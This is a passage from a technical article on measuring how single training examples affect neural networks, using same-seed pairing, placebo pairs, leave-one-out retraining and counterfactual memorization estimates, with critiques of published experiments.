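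Summers and Dinneen appear to have found the opposite. They trained 100 networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let their random choices differ. Accuracy still varied almost as much as if the networks had differed from the start. But their networks kept receiving different data orders or augmentations at every later step, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same. The two experiments also measured different things, since networks in the same basin can still answer individual inputs differently.

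A same-seed pair with one inserted example can resemble either experiment. In training with many epochs, the example returns every epoch, and its first appearance usually comes early enough to make the runs diverge. Language models often see a document only once. If that document comes late, the two runs are identical until then on deterministic hardware, and the document adds only one small perturbation when training is more stable. A researcher can therefore raise ρ by placing the example late, but the comparison then measures only the effect of a late appearance.

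### When ρ is high enough for pairing to help

Published disagreement rates let us estimate ρ for individual predictions. Each possible label scores 1 if the network chooses it and 0 otherwise, so the squared differences between two networks' scores add up to 2 if they choose different labels and 0 if they agree. On average, this sum is 1 − ρ times as large for runs that share a seed as for runs that don't. Dividing the disagreement rate for runs that share a seed by the rate for runs that don't therefore gives 1 − ρ, averaged over the test inputs.

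| Training | Source | Disagreement, same seed and one changed weight | Disagreement, different seeds | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short runs | Jordan | 7.0–7.5% | about 8.5% | 0.12–0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 epochs | Jordan | 5.14% | 5.19% | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 epochs | Summers and Dinneen | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.01 |
| ImageNet photographs, 120 epochs | Summers and Dinneen | 20.6% | 20.7% | about 0 |
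| Small language model | Summers and Dinneen | 17.7% | 17.4% | about 0 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Summers and Dinneen | 0.30% | 0.56% | 0.46 |

The values from Summers and Dinneen are rough because all their one-bit changes started from the same seed. Still, sharing a seed removes about 1% of the variance or less in full-length training on anything harder than handwritten digits. None of these experiments came close to the ρ = 0.9 used in the statistical examples.

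The number of runs needed is proportional to 1 − ρ, so pairing saves about half the runs on MNIST, perhaps 15% in short CIFAR-10 training, and almost nothing in long training. If deterministic operations slow training by 15%, pairing reduces total training time only when ρ is above about 0.15. Sharing seeds without deterministic operations avoids this slowdown, but the hardware then adds differences between runs, which can only lower ρ.

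The correlation also depends on which output is measured. On MNIST, the average test loss had a standard deviation of 0.0022 across all random choices and 0.0011 across one-bit changes to a single seed. The one-bit changes therefore produced a quarter of the variance, which implies a ρ of about 0.75 for the average loss, compared with 0.46 for individual predictions. Researchers should measure ρ on the output they intend to use. Ten pairs are too few for this, because a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86.

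When pairing doesn't help, a researcher can try to reduce σ. Summers and Dinneen averaged each network's predictions over flipped and shifted copies of every test image, which lowered their measures of variability by up to 37% without extra training. Combining this with averaging over several snapshots from one training run lowered them by up to 61%. Averaging helps only if it shrinks the example's effect by less than it shrinks the noise, and neither experiment tested that.

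### What determinism does and doesn't settle

Training is bitwise deterministic if repeating a run gives the same weights, down to the last binary digit. Before their experiments, Kwok and colleagues confirmed that their setup was deterministic by training pairs of runs with no change between them and checking that they remained identical. In such a setup, any difference between two runs with the same seed must come from the change in the data.

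Without determinism, rounding differences can separate the runs in the first few steps, when training is most sensitive and long before a late example appears. The single-weight change that produced a barrier was much smaller than ordinary hardware noise. Even identical weights can give different outputs during measurement. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a language model's answers can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests in a batch, even when the model always picks the most probable token. Both models in a pair should therefore run on the same hardware with the same batch size.

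In larger models, sharing a seed can make runs only slightly more alike than using different seeds. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated one training run of a 1-billion-parameter model twice from its original seed. After identical fine-tuning, the behaviour of the resulting models correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. Models fine-tuned from a single shared run correlated at 0.985.

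Even if training were perfectly deterministic, a single pair of runs couldn't isolate the effect of a document's content. Suppose two runs differ only in whether document x is in the data, and the model trained with x gives a certain answer 3% more probability. Document x caused this difference in the sense that it would not exist without x. But replacing x with an unrelated recipe or weather report might have changed the probability just as much, in either direction. The difference combines the effect of x's content with the divergence that almost any small change would have caused.

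### The placebo pair

A placebo pair, two runs that differ by a change that should be irrelevant to the output, measures that divergence directly. The one-weight experiments are effectively placebo pairs. For a study of training data, a closer placebo is an ordinary, unrelated example put in x's place. It should enter training at the same step as x, appear as often and be about as long, because the timing and size of a change affect how far the runs drift apart.

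Comparing a run where x replaces z with a run where a placebo replaces z also cancels the effect of losing z, since both runs have lost it. The comparison then measures the effect of x relative to an ordinary example. Using several placebos keeps the result from depending on any one of them.

An irrelevant change doesn't alter the distribution of outputs, so placebo differences average zero over many seeds. Their spread shows how large a difference drift alone can produce. In the invented example with photograph x, the margins without x ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. Placebo runs would fall in roughly the same range, so their differences would be at most about 0.4. The differences in the pairs with x also average zero, but they are 1.3 to 1.5 in size, which would be too large for ordinary drift. If the margins without x had ranged from −1 to 3, drift could have explained differences of that size.

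Placebos also let a researcher test, within one seed, whether x affected a particular run more than an ordinary example would have. Suppose the researcher trains 20 networks from the same seed on data that differs in only one position, which holds x for one network and a different placebo for each of the other 19. If x is no different from the placebos, each network has a 1 in 20 chance of having the output furthest from the average of all 20. If the network trained on x is the furthest, the p-value is therefore 0.05.

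This test has low power when ρ is close to zero, because the placebo networks then scatter as widely as networks from 19 different seeds. In that case, x must shift the output by about 2σ to have an even chance of standing out. A positive result applies only to the seed tested, and the placebo runs don't reduce the number of seeds needed to estimate τ.

### Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually for a small number of steps on a smaller dataset. Both runs in a pair start from the same trained weights, past the most sensitive stage of training, so they should drift apart less.

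Evidence from image classifiers supports this. Kwok and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 classes instead of 100. When they fine-tuned from late checkpoints, the loss barrier was zero to two decimal places, even when they changed the weights near the start of fine-tuning by 1% of their initial scale. Networks trained from random weights with the same recipe had much larger barriers.

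The weights still moved apart. For one late checkpoint, the distance between the finished networks was about 39 after a 0.001% change and about 40 after a 1% change. Comparing the weights of two fine-tuned models therefore requires placebo pairs, even when both models have stayed in the same basin.

The effect of longer pretraining was less predictable in language models. For BERT, an early language model, it did not always make fine-tuning more stable, and on two tasks the final checkpoint produced higher barriers than the earlier ones. Longer pretraining can also make OLMo 1B less stable when it is fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

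Differences between seeds can also be large. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this variation came from the small test set of 1,725 examples. After removing that part, Jordan estimated that the models' underlying accuracy varied between seeds with standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points, compared with 0.03 for CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch.

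*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a similar problem in a much newer model, fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Three runs differed only in their seed, which set the starting values of those matrices and the order of the data. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning benchmark, but the typical reasoning text was entirely in Greek in all three. The same fine-tuning procedure can therefore show large seed variation on one measure and almost none on another.

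These fine-tuning results don't give a value for ρ. The spread between seeds shows how much noise there is to remove, and a low loss barrier suggests that a shared seed might remove some of it, but neither shows how strongly two runs' answers correlate. Estimating ρ requires a pilot with placebo pairs from the same checkpoint, measured on the same output as the main experiment. If the placebo runs differ from their partners almost as much as runs with different seeds do, the researcher should plan for as many runs as an independent design would need.

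## Retraining with and without one example

Several research groups have retrained networks with and without a single example. They measured different quantities, from the distance between weights to the loss on one passage, and their findings depended strongly on what they measured.

### Distances between trained weights

Hyland and Tople made 50 to 100 datasets from each of four data sources, leaving a different example out of each dataset, and trained models on thousands of combinations of dataset and seed. They then compared the final weights of runs that shared a seed but not a dataset with those of runs that shared a dataset but not a seed.

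They used logistic regression, a linear model, and neural networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 10 units. They ran each combination of model and data source between 9,800 and 25,700 times. The table compares the largest distance between two same-seed runs with the typical distance between runs with different seeds. The typical distance is estimated as σ_w√(2P), where σ_w is the published standard deviation of a single weight and P is the number of weights in the model.

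| Data source | Training examples | Logistic regression: data changed (largest) | Logistic regression: seed changed (typical) | Network: data changed (largest) | Network: seed changed (typical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of planes and birds | 9,000 | 0.057 | 0.84 | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 10,397 | 0.059 | 0.86 | 7.7 | 23.0 |
| Census records | 29,305 | 0.036 | 1.53 | 3.9 | 11.6 |
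| Forest records | 378,783 | 0.020 | 1.14 | 3.3 | 17.7 |

In logistic regression, the largest change from changing one training example was at most 7% of the typical change from changing the seed. In the networks, the largest was between a fifth and a third of the typical seed change. Most changes from the data were much smaller than these maximums, but the networks had a long tail of unusually large ones. Hyland and Tople suspected that these occurred when the differing example appeared near the start of training, which fits the later finding that networks are most sensitive to small changes early on.

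Removing an example did not noticeably change how much the weights varied between seeds. For the networks trained on photographs, σ_w stayed between 0.44331 and 0.44339 across 100 versions of the dataset. Because σ_w is an average over all weights, it could still not show a wider spread in one output.

Some of the runs also stopped before the network had seen all the data. The networks for the forest records trained for 3,500 steps with 50 examples per step, so they saw only 175,000 of the 378,783 examples. Examples late in the shuffled order therefore had no effect. In about 29% of same-seed pairs, both positions where the datasets differed would have come after training ended, so the two runs should have been identical.

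The distance between two models' weights also doesn't show whether the models behave differently. Hyland and Tople wanted to know how well the randomness in training hides a person's record from someone who sees the weights, so this distance was a natural measure for them. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned from an example needs to measure the model's predictions.

### Influence scores under different seeds

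K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how removing a training image changed the loss on a test image, a comparison called leave-one-out retraining. They retrained from the same initial weights. Their models were small image classifiers that separated handwritten 0s from 1s (1,000 training images from MNIST) or As from Bs (about 800 images from CoMNIST, a similar dataset). Each classifier was at least 95% accurate.

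If the effects were stable, the training images with the largest effects under one seed would also have the largest effects under another. For each of 200 test images, K and Søgaard therefore correlated all the training images' effects under one seed with their effects under another. The table gives the averages. Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few largest values, while Spearman correlation uses only the ranking. Two random rankings would share 10% of their top tenth.

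| What differs between the two sets of scores | MNIST: Pearson | MNIST: Spearman | MNIST: shared top tenth | CoMNIST: Pearson | CoMNIST: Spearman | CoMNIST: shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.043 | 0.037 | 19% | 0.008 | 0.004 | 12% |
| Data order | 0.112 | 0.046 | 17% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 10% |
| Both | 0.238 | 0.050 | 17% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 10% |
| Both, averaged over 20 models | 0.595 | 0.130 | 26% | 0.007 | −0.009 | 10% |

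The first two rows come from only four seeds each, so their values are rough estimates. Changing both sources of randomness should not make scores more stable than changing one, yet the Pearson correlation on MNIST was highest in the third row.

K and Søgaard concluded that a single leave-one-out score is a poor standard for judging other methods, and proposed averaging scores over many models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) credits them with this average, the expected leave-one-out score. Later researchers have argued that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but measures the right thing, which would make averaging the natural remedy for the noise.

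Averaging over 20 models raised the correlation between scores on MNIST from 0.238 to 0.595, a smaller increase than simple statistics would predict. If two single-model scores have a correlation of r and their noise is independent, averages over k models should have a correlation of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.238 and k = 20, this gives 0.86. One possible reason for the gap is that a few seeds produced extreme scores that dominated the averages.

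On CoMNIST, averaging made no visible difference. Even if the correlation of 0.004 reflected a real signal, each average would need about 250 models to reach 0.5. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that a researcher who wants the effect of every training example must repeat such training for each one.

K and Søgaard also tested examples that should have had a strong effect. They added a small mark to 100 MNIST images of 0s and labelled them as 1s, so that the network would learn to read any marked digit as a 1. On marked test images, the average effect of these 100 training images over 20 models was clearly different from that of normal images. In the same test on CoMNIST, leave-one-out scores failed to identify the marked images.

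The MNIST result shows that marked images have an effect on average, but not that any particular one does, because removing one leaves 99 others from which the model can learn the same rule. K and Søgaard illustrate a similar problem with a drawing of two neighbouring points, where removing either one barely moves the boundary between two classes but removing both moves it a long way.

### A significance test for each pair of images

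Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether individual leave-one-out effects could be distinguished from the noise. They trained small convolutional networks with 10 seeds and saved each network after each of its last five epochs, which gave 50 models trained with an example and 50 trained without it. They removed an example by multiplying its loss by zero, which kept it in its batch but stopped its loss from contributing to the gradient.

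For each pair of one training image and one test image, they took the test loss of every model trained without the training image and subtracted the test loss of every model trained with it. This gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 differences, and their average is the estimated effect. They divided this average by √(V/2,500), where V is the variance of the differences, to get a t-statistic, which they converted to a p-value.

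In the largest experiment, the networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effects of 100 training images on 10 test images, or 1,000 pairs, and found a mean p-value of 0.761. They concluded that most effects of single images are too small or unstable to measure reliably.

That conclusion is plausible, but the mean p-value is weak evidence for it. If no image had any effect, a correct test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. A mean well above 0.5 suggests that the test overstates the noise.

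The published formula has two flaws that work in opposite directions. The first makes p-values too small by treating the 2,500 differences as independent observations, although they come from only 100 models. If the two groups are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the formula gives a standard error of 0.028σ, while the correct value for 50 independent models per group is 0.2σ. The five checkpoints from each run are similar, so the effective sample size is closer to 10 per group, which gives a standard error of 0.45σ.

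The second flaw makes them too large. Most of the 2,500 differences compare models from different seeds, so the formula ignores any similarity between runs that share a seed. For this to outweigh the first flaw and produce a mean of 0.761, same-seed runs would need a correlation of about 0.997 or more. The one-weight experiments on MNIST implied a correlation of at most 0.75. Either same-seed runs were far more similar here than in the MNIST experiments, or the calculation differed from the published formula.

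Nguyen and colleagues report that p-values fell as they used more checkpoints per run, and interpret this as greater stability. But adding near-copies of a model would lower the p-values anyway, because the formula divides by a larger number. A paired t-test with one difference per seed would avoid both flaws.

The p-values also have no simple relationship with dataset size. The table gives the mean p-values for the smaller experiments, in which both the initial weights and the data order varied.

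| Three MNIST digits: training images | Mean p-value | CIFAR-10: training images | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 | 100 | 0.665 |
| 60 | 0.421 | 200 | 0.552 |
| 90 | 0.714 | 300 | 0.543 |
| 120 | 0.675 | 400 | 0.619 |
| 150 | 0.331 | 500 | 0.692 |
| 180 | 0.374 | 600 | 0.665 |

The mean p-value is lowest with 30 images, when each image makes up over 3% of the training data. With more images, it rises and falls without a clear trend. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger datasets allow more varied batches, which adds noise, until the effects become so small that their variation shrinks too. The pattern could also be due to chance. All the pairs at one dataset size share the same sample of training images and the same ten seeds, so the 135,000 pairs in the 150-image experiment are far from independent.

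The starting weights mattered more consistently. When all runs started from the same weights and only the data order varied, the mean fell from 0.331 to 0.025 for the 150 MNIST images and from 0.692 to 0.487 for the 500 CIFAR-10 images. An example's effect may therefore be fairly stable across runs that share starting weights, but these results don't show that it would be the same with different starting weights.

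A larger model, a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA, had high p-values (0.786 on the MNIST images and 0.777 on CIFAR-10) even with the same starting weights. Almost none of its pairs had a significant effect.

Every experiment with convolutional networks produced some pairs with low p-values. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using these pairs to evaluate methods that predict influence. Some are probably false alarms, so the pairs would need retesting with new seeds first.

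### Fifty removals under fifty seeds

The appendix of *LoRIF* describes a paired experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The training set was 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The experimenters chose 50 of these sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs.

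To keep same-seed runs aligned, the experimenters left a gap where the removed sequence had been. Each run went through the data three times in batches of eight. If the removed sequence was in batch 40, for example, that batch contained only the other seven sequences, and batch 41 still began with the same sequence as before. All runs therefore took the same number of steps. The experimenters also switched off dropout and used deterministic operations.

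The shorter batch can give the seven remaining sequences slightly more weight. If the program averages the loss over the batch, as is usual, each counts for a seventh of that step instead of an eighth. The other sequences in the batch differ with every shuffle, so averaging over 50 seeds spreads this side effect across the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues' approach can avoid it, because an example with zero loss still takes up a place in the batch.

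The experimenters measured the loss on each of 487 other passages, which gave 24,350 combinations of removed sequence and passage. Following the distributional approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, they averaged each effect over the 50 seeds. They then used these averages to evaluate LoRIF and an earlier method, LoGRA, both of which predict effects from gradients instead of retraining.

For each passage, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the measured and predicted effects of the 50 sequences. The mean correlation over all passages was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

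These correlations show that the averaged effects are not just noise and that some sequences affected the model differently from others. All 487 passages were tested on the same models, so they don't provide 487 independent results. But even if they counted as only one, a correlation of 0.40 across 50 sequences would have a p-value of about 0.004.

*LoRIF* doesn't show which individual sequences have a detectable effect, because it reports no effect sizes, standard errors or significance tests for them. It also doesn't estimate how much pairing reduced the noise. With 50 pairs, a test has 80% power only if the effect is at least 0.4 times the standard deviation of the within-pair differences. Without that standard deviation, we can't tell how many of the 50 sequences would pass the test.

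The noise left after averaging also makes the predictions look worse than they are. If this noise made up half the variance of the averaged effects, even a perfect prediction would correlate with them at only about 0.71. The experimenters could have estimated the noise by comparing the averages from 25 seeds with the averages from the other 25.

*LoRIF* gives narrow confidence intervals for the two correlations, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377. But the intervals come from resampling only the passages, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of seeds or removed sequences. The difference between the two methods might be smaller or reversed with another 50 sequences.

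### One passage in a pretraining run

The experiments so far used small datasets, and most showed the network each example several times. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested the effect of an example that appears only once in pretraining, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They trained 32 models, one for each combination of eight seeds and four versions of the data.

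Three of the four versions of the training run replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters, always within the same surrounding text. The fourth version kept the original row. Runs with the same seed had identical weights until that step.

Speck and Shepard isolated what a model learned from a passage by comparing it with a same-seed model that had seen the other passage instead. After 50 steps, the models predicted the passage they had seen better by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real person. The difference had the same sign in all eight seeds (p < 0.0001).

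By the end of training, neither effect was detectable. The measured difference was 0.0095 nats for the invented person (p = 0.25) and −0.0093 nats for the real one (p = 0.71). With eight seeds, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power was 0.025 nats for the invented person and 0.079 nats for the real one. The early effect for the invented person was above its limit, so the test would probably have detected it if it had persisted. The early effect for the real person was only about half its limit, so it could have persisted undetected.

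The final effect was harder to detect because the effect of the invented passage shrank and the noise grew as the paired runs diverged. The published test results imply that the standard deviation of the within-pair differences rose from about 0.009 to 0.022 nats for that passage, and from 0.011 to 0.069 nats for the other passage. If the true final effect of the invented passage were 0.0095 nats, detecting it with 80% power would take about 42 seeds.

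The choice of comparison also mattered. When Speck and Shepard used models that had kept the original row as the baseline, the largest final difference was 0.052 nats, for a model tested on a passage it had never seen. This difference had the same sign in all eight seeds and was significant after correction for multiple tests. It could not have come from learning the passage, but without the second passage as a control, a researcher could have mistaken a similar difference for a lasting memory.

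Weight distances would have been even more misleading. At the end of training, replacing one row moved the weights 44% as far as changing the seed, and a row of random characters moved them as far as a row of fluent text. The distance was tiny after 50 steps, when the model had measurably learned the passage, but large at the end, when the passage's effect was no longer detectable. The examples with the largest distances in Hyland and Tople's experiments are therefore not necessarily the ones the networks learned most from.

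Pairing also helped very little on Speck and Shepard's main measure, the loss barrier between each model and the one that kept the original row, because the barriers for the two fluent passages correlated at only about 0.06 across seeds. The passage tests were exploratory and covered only one pair of passages at one point early in training. The effect of a document that appears near the end of training would have less time to fade.

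### Typical examples and strong ones

Retraining with 10 to 50 seeds is usually not enough to separate a typical example's effect from noise. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* similarly reports that noise from retraining often hides the effect of removing one data point. Readers can't tell from most of these experiments how small the effect is, because they don't report confidence intervals for individual examples.

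Speck and Shepard do provide such a limit for one broad output. The choice between their two fluent passages changed the final loss on unrelated text by −0.0004 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0014 to 0.0005. This average would not show whether either passage changed the model's answer to a specific question about its subject.

Researchers can sometimes study typical examples as a group without repeating each run with different seeds. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes 200 training runs of a network for crystals, each with a different record removed from a set of 35,476. The loss after retraining tended to be higher for records whose neighbours had very different values of the property being predicted. Because each record had only one run, and all runs used the same seed, this pattern describes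 the records as a group. The paper warns that the individual results are not averages over training randomness.

There is better evidence that a few examples have strong effects. In K and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, averaging over 20 models raised the Pearson correlation to 0.595 but the Spearman correlation only to 0.130. This would happen if a few training images had large, repeatable effects while the ranking of the rest remained mostly noise. The CoMNIST results show no such group, so a dataset may have few such examples or none.

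An example's effect is easier to detect when the dataset is small, when no similar examples can replace it, and when the test closely matches what the model learns from it. The best test is often the example itself, as it was for Speck and Shepard's passages shortly after they were inserted. Retraining separately for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so researchers looking for examples with large effects often use models trained on random subsets of the data instead.

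## Counterfactual memorization from models trained on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang calculated that measuring the effects of 50,000 training images one at a time, with standard errors below 0.1, would take millions of runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks on random subsets of the data and used all of them to estimate the effect of every image.

### The estimator

The researcher draws m random subsets, each containing a chosen fraction r of the training data, and trains one model on each subset with a new seed. For a given example x, n_IN of these models are trained with x (the IN models) and n_OUT are trained without it (the OUT models). The estimated effect of x is the average output of the IN models minus the average output of the OUT models.

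This difference is the counterfactual memorization of x when measured on x itself, and the counterfactual influence of x on another input when measured on that input.

The researcher can use the same set of models for every example by sorting them again into IN and OUT groups. Model 17 might be an IN model for photograph 1 and an OUT model for photograph 2. Because the subsets are random, the other training examples appear about equally often in both groups, and their effects cancel on average. Medical researchers use the same method when they test several drugs at once by tossing a separate coin for each drug and patient. Measuring influence on more test inputs requires no extra training either.

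The standard error is √(v_IN/n_IN + v_OUT/n_OUT), where v_IN and v_OUT are the variances of the output within each group. Both include seed noise and variation from the rest of the subset, so they are larger than in a comparison on one fixed dataset.

For a right-or-wrong score, the variance p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when half of the models answer correctly. No output between 0 and 1 can have a higher variance, so the standard error is at most 0.5√(1/n_IN + 1/n_OUT). The table gives this maximum for two studies.

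| Study | Data | Models | Subset fraction | IN and OUT models | Worst-case standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Zhang | MNIST, CIFAR-100 | 4,000 for each | 70% | 2,800 and 1,200 | 0.017 |
| Feldman and Zhang | ImageNet | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 and 600 | 0.024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three text collections | 400 for each | 25% | 100 and 300 | 0.058 |

For a given number of models, the worst case is smallest when r is 50%. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to τ because they are more like the full dataset, but they leave fewer OUT models. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

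### Why networks memorize rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason why an accurate network has to memorize some labels. It divides each class into subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail.

Suppose the training data contain only one example from a subpopulation. If the subpopulation makes up about one in n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, memorizing the example's label noticeably improves accuracy. If the subpopulation is much rarer, memorizing the label does almost no good. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, so the best strategy is to memorize the label either way. A network that does this will also memorize outliers and some mislabelled examples.

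Not memorizing can raise an algorithm's error rate substantially. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples would be the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that failed to learn these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

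Feldman himself defines memorization by removing one example from the full dataset. On average over training sets, mean memorization equals the generalization gap, which is accuracy on training examples minus accuracy on new ones.

Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks classified 72.3% of the test images correctly. If they also classified nearly all of their training images correctly, the average memorization was about 0.28, or 16 times the worst-case standard error. An image's effect on its own prediction is therefore often easy to detect. Of the 50,000 training images, 18,099 had memorization estimates above 0.25.

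The results on ImageNet support the claim that memorization is useful. About 32% of the training images had memorization estimates of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size.

Strong effects on other images are much rarer. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorization estimate of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The affected test images made up 0.33%, 8.88% and 2.92% of the test sets, and most were paired with only one training image. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

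The influence threshold of 0.15 is about six worst-case standard errors on ImageNet and almost nine on CIFAR-100. Noise alone would push almost no pairs above it, even in a search of tens of millions. Estimates just above the threshold are still likely to be too high, because overestimated pairs are more likely to pass it. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the search on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 models, about 82% of the pairs found with one set were also found with the other.

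They also tested the selected CIFAR-100 training images by removing them all and retraining. Across 100 runs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This confirms that the removed images have a large effect as a group, but it doesn't confirm the effect for each pair of training and test images. Still, most of the affected test images had only one strongly influential training image, so the drop would be hard to explain unless many of the individual effects were real.

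A faster version of the method failed. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the data, then kept everything except its last layer and retrained only that layer on each random subset. This was 720 times as fast, but only 38 training images had memorization estimates above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed layers had already been trained on every image, so even the "OUT" models were influenced by the image they were supposed to exclude.

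### Documents in language models

Zhang and colleagues applied the estimator to three collections of mostly English text: news articles (RealNews), web pages (C4) and Wikipedia articles (Wiki40B). They took the first 2,097,152 documents from each collection and trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents.

A worst-case standard error of 0.058 would make many scores hard to interpret, because 85% of the RealNews documents never scored above 0.2. The actual noise was evidently much lower, because each output is the share of tokens predicted correctly, averaged over a whole document. Zhang and colleagues ranked the documents by memorization using separate groups of models. With 96 models per group, or about 24 IN and 72 OUT models for each document, the correlation between the groups' rankings was already levelling off near 1.

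The highest scores went to text in unusual forms, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and documents in several languages. One press report in capitals scored 0.65 and a soup recipe scored 0.58. News reports about specific events tended to come next, with one about a suspended student scoring 0.28. Texts written from a template scored low, and two nearly identical notices about stock options both scored 0.04. The most difficult texts also scored low, because even the IN models could not predict them well.

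Among RealNews documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). The subset fraction helps explain this. If a document has one near-copy, the copy is missing from 75% of the subsets, so the document can still score almost as high as a unique one. If it has ten near-copies, all ten are missing from only about 6% of the subsets (0.75 to the tenth power), so most OUT models were trained on much the same text.

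A score from 25% subsets can therefore greatly exceed the effect of removing the document from the full collection, where all its other copies remain. The scores also reflect unusually long training. Each model went through its data 60 times. Accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes, while memorization kept growing. A language model that sees each document once would probably memorize much less.

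Zhang and colleagues measured influence by comparing the same IN and OUT models on documents that none of the models had trained on. The table gives four of their RealNews examples.

| Relationship between the training document and the new document | Memorization of the training document | Influence on the new document |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Almost the same report on another website | 0.165 | 0.121 |
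| Same ice hockey game, slightly different wording | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| Same product recall, one report much more detailed | 0.209 | 0.036 |

The training document about the product recall had a higher memorization score than the one about the hockey game, but about half the influence, because the two recall reports shared less text. For most new documents, every training document's influence was close to zero.

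Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable relationship between documents when the estimated influence was below 0.02. Noise could easily produce values of this size. Among 2 million estimates with no real effect, the largest would typically be about five standard errors above zero, which is 0.02 if the standard error is just 0.004.

### How many models are enough

Rankings of memorization became stable with about a hundred models because, for many documents, training on the document greatly changed a model's performance on it. Influence on other inputs is usually weaker and takes more models to measure. In *How Many Trained Neural Networks Are Needed for Influence Estimation*, Doubov, Cao and colleagues (2022) found that Feldman and Zhang's method needs many models, but that the exact number is hard to determine because it depends on training randomness and on the difficulty of the test example.

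The number of networks needed to detect one training example's effect on accuracy depends on the test image's difficulty. Suppose the image's margin is normally distributed across networks with standard deviation σ, and the training example raises it by 0.1σ. If half of the networks already classify the image correctly, detecting the rise in accuracy with 80% power takes about 2,500 networks per group. If 98% already do, it takes about 14,000, because few networks have margins close enough to zero for the shift to change the classification. Detecting the rise in the margin itself takes about 1,570 per group in both cases, so the margin is the better measure when it is available.

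Studying a large group of examples requires far fewer models. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, train only two, one on each half of a dataset. Each record therefore has one IN model and one OUT model, and its score is the difference between the log-probabilities they assign to its text. If the score covers all the tokens used in training, the expected average score over records equals the generalization gap in loss.

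With this method, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied how fine-tuned language models memorize names, addresses and other sensitive details. Memorization kept growing after the models reached their lowest loss on new text, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs. But a single record's score also includes the seed noise of both models and the effects of all the other records that differ between the two halves. The researchers acknowledge that comparing models with and without a record is more direct.

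### Estimating all the effects together

Subtracting the two averages treats the rest of each subset as noise. But the researcher knows which examples each subset contained, and can use regression to account for them. For each test image, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a linear formula:

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_N z_N

Here z₁ is 1 if the subset contained training image 1 and 0 otherwise, and so on for all N training images. The coefficient θ₁ estimates the effect of image 1 while holding the other images constant.

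CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each test image requires 50,000 coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data, at 17 seconds each on one A100 GPU. They fit the coefficients with lasso, which penalizes the sum of their absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This builds in the assumption that each prediction depends mainly on a small share of the training images.

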